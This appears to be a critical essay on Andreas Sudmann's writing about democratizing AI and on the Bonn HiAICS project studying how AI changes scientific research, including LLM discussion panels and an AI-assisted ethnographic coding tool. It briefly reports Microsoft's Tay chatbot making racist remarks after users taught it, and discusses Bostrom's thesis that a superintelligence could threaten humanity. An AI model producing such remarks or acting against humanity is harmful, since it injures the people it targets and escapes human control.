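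In 2025, researchers at Anthropic found that a language model writing a rhymed couplet had chosen the rhyme word before it began the second line. When they suppressed the word "rabbit" inside the network, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This gave causal evidence about an internal step, which Sudmann's three examples could not supply. But the researchers' method gave them a satisfying account of only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, so the model was still mostly a black box.

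A German Research Foundation (DFG) grant funded Sudmann's further work on the subject from 2019. The DFG's project description, *Media and Infrastructures of Artificial Intelligence*, concentrates on computer vision and on transfer learning, in which a network reuses what it learned from one task for another. He planned to compare what experts say about media with how they use them at work, and to study how they deal with opacity. The project was to run until 2022, but the Bonn group's profile describes it as on hold.

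### OpenAI's promise

OpenAI's founders promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity, free from the need to earn money, and to distribute it as widely as possible. Sudmann searched the company's website for what this meant in practice and found that it published papers at the main conferences, released software tools and wrote blog posts, as did Facebook, Microsoft and many others. OpenAI's research also resembled DeepMind's, since both companies trained programs by trial and error in games and other simulations and hoped to build a general artificial intelligence. He suspects that companies release software largely to display their abilities, outdo one another and attract scarce talent.

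He stops short of dismissing the promise as publicity and prefers to ask how learning algorithms change "instrumental rationality", the kind of reasoning that looks only for efficient means to a given end. This is disappointing, because his own distinction between access and control would have led to more direct questions, such as who could overrule OpenAI's directors and who decided what it published. The essay relies on web pages he consulted in March 2018. A month later OpenAI issued a charter saying it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, but he didn't take this into account in the revised version.

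Some of the essay's facts also need correcting. OpenAI announced its founding in December 2015, not October. Its backers had pledged a billion dollars, whereas Sudmann writes that the founders invested more than that. The Toronto team of 2012 cut the error rate in image recognition from about 26 to 15 per cent, not by more than half, as he says. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero, which taught itself Go in three days and beat an earlier version by 100 games to 0, did know the rules, though it used no records of human games. These mistakes don't affect his argument much.

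His doubts about the company's form proved justified. In 2019 he noted that OpenAI had become a "capped-profit" company, which may pay its investors only up to a limit. In October 2025 it turned its business into a public benefit corporation, a company that pursues a stated public purpose as well as profit. A non-profit foundation controls the corporation. He was wrong to rule out secrecy for OpenAI on the grounds that it would destroy the company's identity. In 2023 OpenAI released GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or training method, and the company kept growing.

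In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two language models, so anyone could run and adapt them. It did not publish their training data. Users therefore gained access to the finished models but no control over how OpenAI made them, which is close to what Sudmann had criticized in 2019.

### Data and democratic control

Sudmann's main objection to open-source programmes is that they leave out the data. People have little control over what others collect about them, and even careful people depend on their friends being careful too. He mentions Cambridge Analytica, the consultancy that worked for Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. Until 2015, a Facebook user who gave an app certain permissions could also give it friends' personal information without asking them. Free software does not prevent this. He therefore wants democratic standards for how all data is handled, and regards the debate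 on open AI as only part of that task.

His other example is Tay, a chatbot Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016, which users quickly taught to make racist and antisemitic remarks. Sudmann uses it to argue that prejudice comes less from algorithms than from the people who produce and label the data, including the click workers discussed in Engemann's chapter. Tay shows that data matter, but it is a poor example of prejudice introduced by labelling, because it picked up the remarks from conversations that no click worker had labelled.

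The essay is weakest on remedies. Sudmann finds it hard to think of any law or institution that can protect people from the dangers of AI and the misuse of data. Yet in the introduction to the same volume he mentions the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, which already set legal requirements for data protection. The regulation would have been an obvious starting point for discussing what the law can do, even though it doesn't give citizens control over AI.

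### On the dangers of AI

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that a machine intelligence far beyond our own could be the greatest threat to humanity. Sudmann calls this thesis alarmist but doesn't say it is false, and he allows that the rapid progress of deep learning may have made the situation different from earlier scares. Nobody can foresee the future of AI, he writes, or know where people might take a wrong path. He also rejects the idea that technology is neutral and only its use counts, since it matters whether the technology is nuclear or wind power.

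Bostrom had also questioned whether openness makes AI safer, arguing that nobody should hand out a button that could do great harm to everyone. Sudmann finds this odd, because nuclear weapons show how hard it is to keep such a button to oneself. He adds that he does not equate AI with nuclear weapons, and he rightly notes that complete secrecy is not the only alternative to transparency. But the nuclear example does not fully support his objection, because a secret that is hard to keep may still be worth keeping for a while, and states have in fact slowed the spread of nuclear weapons. In the introduction, Sudmann gives a fuller version of Bostrom's view, from a 2017 article: openness about safety measures and goals can be good, while openness about source code may not be.

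Sudmann is more worried about the present. He argues that deep learning is already a powerful and dangerous means of surveillance because it can interpret what cameras record, and that OpenAI's statements about a distant human-level AI leave this out. He considers undemocratic states that use AI against their opponents, and perhaps terrorists who use it for cyberattacks, more urgent dangers than the power of the big technology companies, but he does not rank these dangers against Bostrom's superintelligence. He thinks it is short-sighted to treat the companies simply as enemies of a democratic digital culture.

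Sudmann advises against speculating about the distant future and recommends care with sceptical claims about what AI cannot do. His caution about sceptical claims has held up very well, but his advice against speculation is harder to follow, since anyone who expects fast progress has a reason to think ahead. Sudmann himself does so when he asks what would happen if open AI fell into the wrong hands.

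### Reception and later talks

Alexander Godulla reviewed the volume in the journal *Communicatio Socialis* in 2020. The catalogue entry for *The Democratization of Artificial Intelligence* includes his praise for the book's unusually wide range of perspectives and its interest to teachers and researchers looking for new ideas. But most chapters offer more interpretation than measurement, and the contributors don't share a definition of democratization, so readers have to compare their meanings themselves.

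Sudmann returned to the subject on 20 March 2024 in an online talk at KTH's *Conference on Artificial Intelligence and Architecture* in Stockholm. The programme lists the talk as "The Democratization of Artificial Intelligence. A Critique", with the keywords critique, politics and machine learning. The Bonn group's *News & Events* lists it as a keynote.

By July 2026, Sudmann was asking whether each danger of AI needs its own critique, or whether critics should look more closely at the social conditions that connect them. He raised the question in a talk to the software company Oracle in Berlin, which the Bonn group summarizes in *Latest Activities*. He listed deepfakes, surveillance, environmental costs, biased algorithms, autonomous weapons and job losses, and described the dangers as apparently significant and far-reaching.

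## Research in Bonn on how AI changes the sciences, 2020 to 2026

In *How does working with AI impact on research?*, a portrait of Jens Schröter for the Volkswagen Foundation, Lohmann traces the Bonn project back to the 2019 journal issue. Working on that issue led Schröter to ask what part AI plays in producing knowledge. He and Sudmann found two partners outside media studies, the historian of science Anna Echterhölter in Vienna and the computer scientist Alexander Waibel in Karlsruhe. The group is named after its question, "How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?", or HiAICS for short. Schröter leads the group and Sudmann coordinates it.

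The group held its first workshop in June 2020, by video because of the pandemic. The Volkswagen Foundation, a research funder independent of the car company, granted the group 1.4 million euros in December 2021, and the main phase began on 1 August 2022, according to the Bonn group's *News & Events*. This phase opened with a conference at the Sorbonne that October and closed with one in Bonn from 25 to 27 March 2026. Sudmann was a guest professor in Regensburg, where Dotzler holds the chair of media studies, from 2020 to 2022, while the group was planning.

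The University of Bonn announced how the four would divide the work. Echterhölter studies sociology, particularly how older statistical methods sorted people into categories. Schröter examines where the AI techniques came from and what they do well or badly. Waibel's team builds software to analyse and summarize texts and lectures about AI in research. Sudmann does the media ethnography, observing how researchers use AI to store, generate, process, distribute and present information.

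The group identified 144 projects that use AI and chose one each from film studies, sociology and the geosciences for close study, according to Lohmann. Three cases are few for such a broad question, but Schröter doesn't expect a single answer because he finds research too varied for one "AI effect".

### Fieldwork among scientists

An ethnographer spends time with a group, watching what people do and asking them about it. Anthropologists took this method into AI laboratories in the 1980s. Diana Forsythe, for example, found that the builders of expert systems treated knowledge as something to extract from an expert's head, and overlooked much of what people know only from working together.

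Sudmann and Anne Dippel, who has also written and edited books on computer simulation, wrote the chapter "AI ethnography" for a 2023 handbook of critical AI studies. According to the Bonn group's *Latest Activities*, the chapter covers the field's concept, history and methods, and what it contributes to the criticism of AI. Its main contribution is probably detail about how research is done. When a published paper reports that a network found a pattern, an ethnographer can also learn who cleaned the data, which results the team threw away and why it believed the ones it kept.

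In May and June 2023 Sudmann visited the Sorbonne Center for Artificial Intelligence (SCAI) and LOCEAN, a Paris laboratory for oceanography and climate research. In September he observed the computer scientist Evangelos Pournaras and his team in Leeds. He then went to the United States, where he studied the work of Kenneth Kunkel and his colleagues on extreme weather at the North Carolina Institute for Climate Studies. He also asked researchers there about AI in neurology, teaching and philosophy. From February 2024 he returned several times to Zurich, where film scholars have been developing VIAN, a program for analysing and annotating films, since 2017.

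On many of these visits, Sudmann talked with his hosts rather than observing them at length. This let him compare many disciplines but gave him less chance to see how people work when nobody is asking them questions. Schröter told Lohmann that it is hard to win people's trust, and that the researchers can't be sure people behave as they would without them. Some of the hosts Sudmann was studying also became collaborators. Pournaras, the mathematician Gérard Biau and the computer scientist Isabelle Bloch all contributed to the group's 2023 book.

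In July 2025 he and Schröter held a discussion in Zurich with four other scholars, which the group published as HiAICS's *Gruppendiskussion Zürich* (2026). Thomas Klinkert, who teaches French, Italian and Spanish literature, doesn't use AI. He described a case in which someone gave a language model all the materials for a course, had it predict the exam questions, and successfully memorised its answers. Elias Zimmermann uses AI daily to read handwriting for an edition of the writer Annemarie Schwarzenbach. His program uses a transformer, the same type of network as ChatGPT, but he needs exact transcriptions rather than conversation.

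The group has published much more about whom Sudmann met than about what he observed. The announcement of the final conference, HiAICS's *AI in Research*, gives the group's most general finding, that the introduction of AI into research is usually disputed. Schröter mentions a less surprising result, that there is never enough computing power or money. He also noticed that researchers keep checking whether other teams have better AI.

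In March 2024, Sudmann published an article on climate research in the computer magazine *c't*, subtitled "Artificial intelligence is transforming climate research" (in translation). A year later, Schröter still thought it possible that AI would be slow to enter the field, because the field's simulations already work well. In weather forecasting, at least, Sudmann was closer to the truth. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts put an AI model into regular service in February 2025, alongside its conventional one. Climate projections are harder because a network trained on past weather may fail in conditions nobody has yet observed.

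### *Beyond Quantity* and the "end of theory"

The group's first book, *Beyond Quantity*, appeared in November 2023. In it, Sudmann, Echterhölter and colleagues (2023) discuss "subsymbolic" AI, mainly neural networks. They suggest that it handles problems of quality, such as fuzziness and uncertainty, in a new way, so its importance for science goes beyond processing large amounts of data. Sudmann had already written about quantity and quality in his book on television. *Beyond Quantity* has chapters on medicine, cultural heritage, the social sciences and other fields, and one by Schröter and Sudmann on how media shape AI's potential in research.

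The thesis is plausible for tasks such as recognizing a face in a bad photograph, for which nobody could write down adequate rules. But the older symbolic AI can deal with vagueness too. Bloch explained in an interview with HiAICS that she began by using logic and fuzzy sets to describe the spatial relations between structures in medical images. In a fuzzy set, something can belong to a category partially, so one organ can be "near" another to degree 0.7. She now combines such methods with deep learning. A network's output of 0.7 is a good measure of uncertainty only if the network is right about 70 per cent of the time when it gives that number.

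Sudmann, Echterhölter and Schröter (2025), in *How is Artificial Intelligence Changing Science?*, set out the programme more fully. They wrote most of the essay in 2019 and revised it for publication. It discusses four theses about what is new in AI: that data are replacing theory, that training is replacing programming, that neural networks are quasi-analog, and that they handle vagueness and uncertainty on a new level. The last two are Sudmann's own. The quasi-analog thesis now rests partly on the fact that networks store their weights as floating-point numbers, though many other programs use such numbers too. On programming, Sudmann and his co-authors point out that people still have to design models, prepare data and evaluate results, often by writing ordinary code.

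They give most space to the "end of theory", which the journalist Chris Anderson proclaimed in 2008. Anderson argued that with enough data, correlations would make causal explanations and models unnecessary. Sudmann and his co-authors test this on the search for the Higgs boson, a particle that physicists had predicted in the 1960s and found in 2012 at the Large Hadron Collider near Geneva. The collider produces nearly a billion proton collisions per second. The clearest sign of a Higgs boson, its decay into two pairs of particles called muons and antimuons, occurs about once in 10 trillion collisions:

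10,000,000,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 per second = 10,000 seconds, or nearly three hours

There are too many collisions for any person to look through, so physicists train programs to do it. They train them on collisions simulated according to theory, for which the right answers are known, and then apply them to measured collisions. Theory therefore determines what the programs look for, so Anderson's thesis fails in this case.

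The Higgs search is a convincing example but an easy one, because particle physics has some of the best theories in science. AlphaFold, which the essay mentions only briefly, would have been a harder test, because DeepMind's program predicts the shapes of proteins very well without explaining how they fold. The physicists of 2012 also relied mainly on large collections of decision trees, so their search is no evidence for the theses about neural networks. Sudmann and his co-authors warn against applying the case directly to other fields and note that physicists also use machine learning to look for effects that no theory predicts.

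Scholars disagree about whether a machine can have a new idea. The philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce used the word abduction for reasoning from a surprising observation to a hypothesis that would explain it. The media philosopher Matteo Pasquinelli argues that neural networks cannot do this because they only generalize from existing data. The geographer Rob Kitchin thinks that data-driven science includes some abduction. Sudmann and colleagues take a middle position based on clustering, in which a program sorts unlabelled data into groups of similar items. If the program divides patients with one diagnosis into two clear groups, a doctor may suspect two diseases, an idea that came from the program and the doctor together.

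They add that clusters are not neutral, because existing social categories shape data about people. For example, colonial officials in British India are said to have stabilized the caste system by counting people by caste. A program that later finds groups in such records may be rediscovering the officials' categories.

In a radio interview in May 2023, Sudmann went further than he had in the essay, saying that AI models would soon identify problems people had been unaware of and produce new scientific findings themselves. By the end of 2026 they had done so, most clearly in mathematics.

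### Conversations with and between language models

Sudmann edited *ChatGPT und andere "Quatschmaschinen"* (2023) with Anna Tuschling and Dotzler. The title puns on "quatschen" (to chat) and "Quatsch" (nonsense). The contributors talked with language models and published the conversations with comments, to document a moment when the technology was new to most people. Andreas Weich of the Leibniz Institute for Educational Media later recommended the book as an original historical analysis. According to *Latest Activities*, he called it "diverse, kaleidoscopic, eclectic" and valued it as a record of events less than three years old. The dialogues can't show what language models do in general, because the answers vary and the models soon changed, but that matters less in a historical document.

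In May 2025, for HiAICS's *ChatGPT 4-turbo interviews Gemini 2.5 Pro*, Sudmann asked ChatGPT to put ten questions to Gemini about AI in research, and relayed the questions and answers between them. HiAICS then organized panels of three or more models on climate science, economics, literary studies and other subjects, usually with Gemini as moderator.

The prompts soon became stricter. The first climate panel could discuss freely. For the economics panel in June 2025, a "cardinal rule" forbade the models to write each other's lines, which suggests that some had been doing so. Other prompts ruled out lists, summaries and routine praise. *LLM discussion "How will science communication change over the next 10 years"* (Weitz, Begenat and Sudmann, 2026) applied the format to public communication in March 2026, with Gemini, Claude and Grok. In August the group published another version with newer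 models and a limit of seven or eight sentences per turn.

Two outside researchers wrote responses. Julie Deshayes of LOCEAN praised the climate panel for connecting local knowledge with global trends. Sarah Pink, who directs research on possible futures at Monash University in Australia, criticized a panel on how people will live in 2050. The group asked the models to reply to her and told them not to just agree with her. It then asked ChatGPT to comment on the whole exchange.

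The panels are a good way to collect arguments and to see a model's habits. The group found the models in the literary studies panel very optimistic, for instance. But the prompts partly determine the results. If a model disagrees with Pink after being told to find counter-arguments, this does not show that it would have disagreed without that instruction. To learn how the models differ, the group would have to run the same panel many times, with the roles exchanged.

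### The AI Co-Ethnographer

*The AI Co-Ethnographer* (Retkowski, Sudmann and Waibel, 2025) uses AI to help with ethnography. Fabian Retkowski, a computer scientist in Waibel's group, presented the paper at a workshop in Albuquerque in May 2025. It deals with coding, which in qualitative research means attaching labels, or codes, to passages of an interview. A researcher might mark every remark about money with "funding" and then compare those remarks. Coding is slow, and two people seldom code the same text alike.

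Earlier programs mostly assigned codes that people had already chosen. The new system also creates the codes, and it works in four stages. A language model first reads each interview separately and suggests codes with short descriptions. It then merges the suggestions into one codebook for all the interviews. For each code, it goes through every interview in full and copies the relevant passages word for word, so that a program can find them in the transcript. Finally, it compares all the passages under each code and writes three to five findings. Researchers can correct the codebook before the third stage or supply their own.

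Retkowski and colleagues used Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They tested it on three of the group's own interviews with researchers who use or study AI, and on three from CVDQuoding, a published collection of interviews with women at risk of heart disease.

The first test compared the system's codebook for the HiAICS interviews with those of two human coders. Three evaluators judged how the codes in each pair of codebooks were related. A code scores 1 if it matches one in the other codebook, 0.7 if one is a broader version of the other, 0.5 if they partly overlap and 0 if it has no counterpart. If several relations apply, the highest counts. The final score is the average of the two codebooks' averages. Suppose one codebook contains "funding" and "trust", and the other "money", "doubts about data" and "career". "Funding" matches "money", "trust" partly overlaps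 with "doubts about data", and "career" has no counterpart:

First codebook: (1 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 0.75

Second codebook: (1 + 0.5 + 0) ÷ 3 = 0.50

Final score: (0.75 + 0.50) ÷ 2 = 0.625

The two people's codebooks scored 0.584 against each other. The system's codebook scored 0.638 against one person's and 0.545 against the other's, so it differed from them about as much as they differed from each other. The system tended toward general themes, while the people sometimes added codes for an individual's experience, such as "Biographical Context". However, the evaluators disagreed considerably. For one pair of codebooks, one evaluator found 35 relations and another found 101.

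In the second test, Retkowski and colleagues gave the system a codebook made by a person. Evaluators then judged whether each code fitted its passage, without knowing whether a person or the system had assigned it.

| Interviews | Codes judged relevant, human | Codes judged relevant, AI |
|---|---|---|
| CVDQuoding | 80.6% | 76.0% |
| HiAICS | 74.0% | 56.0% |

The system came close to the human coders on the heart disease interviews but did much worse on the group's own. Retkowski and colleagues offer three likely reasons: the heart disease interviews follow fixed questions, they are about half as long, and the HiAICS transcripts contain errors from automatic speech recognition. With only three interviews of each kind, the test can't show which reason matters most.

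In the last test, three experts rated the system's 151 findings from 1 to 5. The averages were 3.42 for grounding in the data, 3.76 for relevance and 3.29 for insight. Ten of the 31 codes led to at least one finding with an average of 4 or more. Retkowski and colleagues conclude that the system "reliably identifies theoretically relevant patterns", which is too strong. The experts hardly agreed on which findings were insightful, and the highest correlation between any two of them was 0.25, where 1 would be perfect agreement. They also rated no findings by human ethnographers, so the system's scores can't be compared with theirs.

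The system is useful as a second reader that suggests codes a researcher might have missed. It is much less of an ethnographer than its name implies, because it reads only transcripts, while an ethnographer also notices things like who falls silent when the professor comes in. Retkowski and colleagues acknowledge this limit and propose adding field notes, and eventually gestures and images. They call the system an "epistemic medium", meaning a medium that helps to produce knowledge and itself needs critical examination, rather than a mere tool or a quasi-human colleague. In June 2026 the group released the program as open source, with a check that quotations occur in the interviews. Newer models would probably handle long interviews better than Llama 3.3, but a human comparison would still be needed.

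### Prediction and explanation

In August 2026 the group began publishing a series of interviews that Sudmann had conducted the year before. His question to the literary scholar Alexandre Gefen concerned a central theme of the project, that AI often predicts well from correlations without giving a causal explanation. The philosopher Bas van Fraassen had argued that science aims at theories that fit everything observable but need not be true about hidden causes. Sudmann asked whether AI might push the sciences towards this view, and whether the search for causes could lose its value.

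Gefen answered that some sciences need a causal model. He also thought that AI makes it harder to apply Karl Popper's criterion that a scientific claim must be open to refutation. This is only partly right, since anyone can check whether a forecast of rain was correct, though it is harder to say what went wrong if it wasn't. Van Fraassen's view also offers less support for prediction without theory than the question implies, because he was describing what scientists should believe about their theories and didn't suggest doing without them.

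Sudmann's questions often assume a deep change, but the answers are often more modest. He asked Xavier Fresquet, then deputy director of SCAI, how the centre brings about an "epistemological shift" in fields such as physics. Fresquet replied that it depends on people, and later said that SCAI could produce small, local shifts but no revolution. The film scholar Malte Hagener told Sudmann about using ChatGPT to turn scanned catalogues of Super 8 films into tables, a job he would once have given to student assistants. The tables contained mistakes but still saved work. Hagener's use of ChatGPT fits the expectation in the 2025 essay that most scholars would start with standard uses of AI.

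At its final conference, HiAICS extended the question to simulated data, asking whether research loses touch with reality when scientists train and test AI on data from other models. In the announcement, HiAICS described a possible "loss of indexicality", which recalls Engemann's argument that people who label pictures connect data to things. One of its examples is a 2022 study, co-written by Kunkel, that used machine learning to detect weather fronts and extreme rainfall in past and future climates. The researchers needed simulations because future climates cannot be measured.

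Simulated data become a danger when no measurements are available to test the result, or when nobody compares the result with them. Simulated data alone aren't the problem. Physicists trained their programs on simulated collisions and then searched real ones, and even in traditional forecasting only about a tenth of the data in a global weather model come from instruments.

Schröter had already told Lohmann in 2025 that there is no AI revolution. Sudmann, whose emphasis is different, argued in a talk in Hamburg that September that media scholars should try out AI methods themselves, because practice and social criticism can improve each other even though they remain in tension. In October he gave a keynote on AI as an epistemic medium for the Charité hospital's graduate school and the Berlin University Alliance, and discussed how media shape what counts as evidence in medicine.

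The University of Bonn had announced a monograph and an edited volume for 2026, and after the final conference the group said it was turning to publishing its results. *Latest Activities* still described Sudmann as research project manager in July 2026, and the group kept publishing his interviews until October. The group's profile of Sudmann lists him as a Privatdozent in Bochum since 2017 but mentions no permanent professorship.
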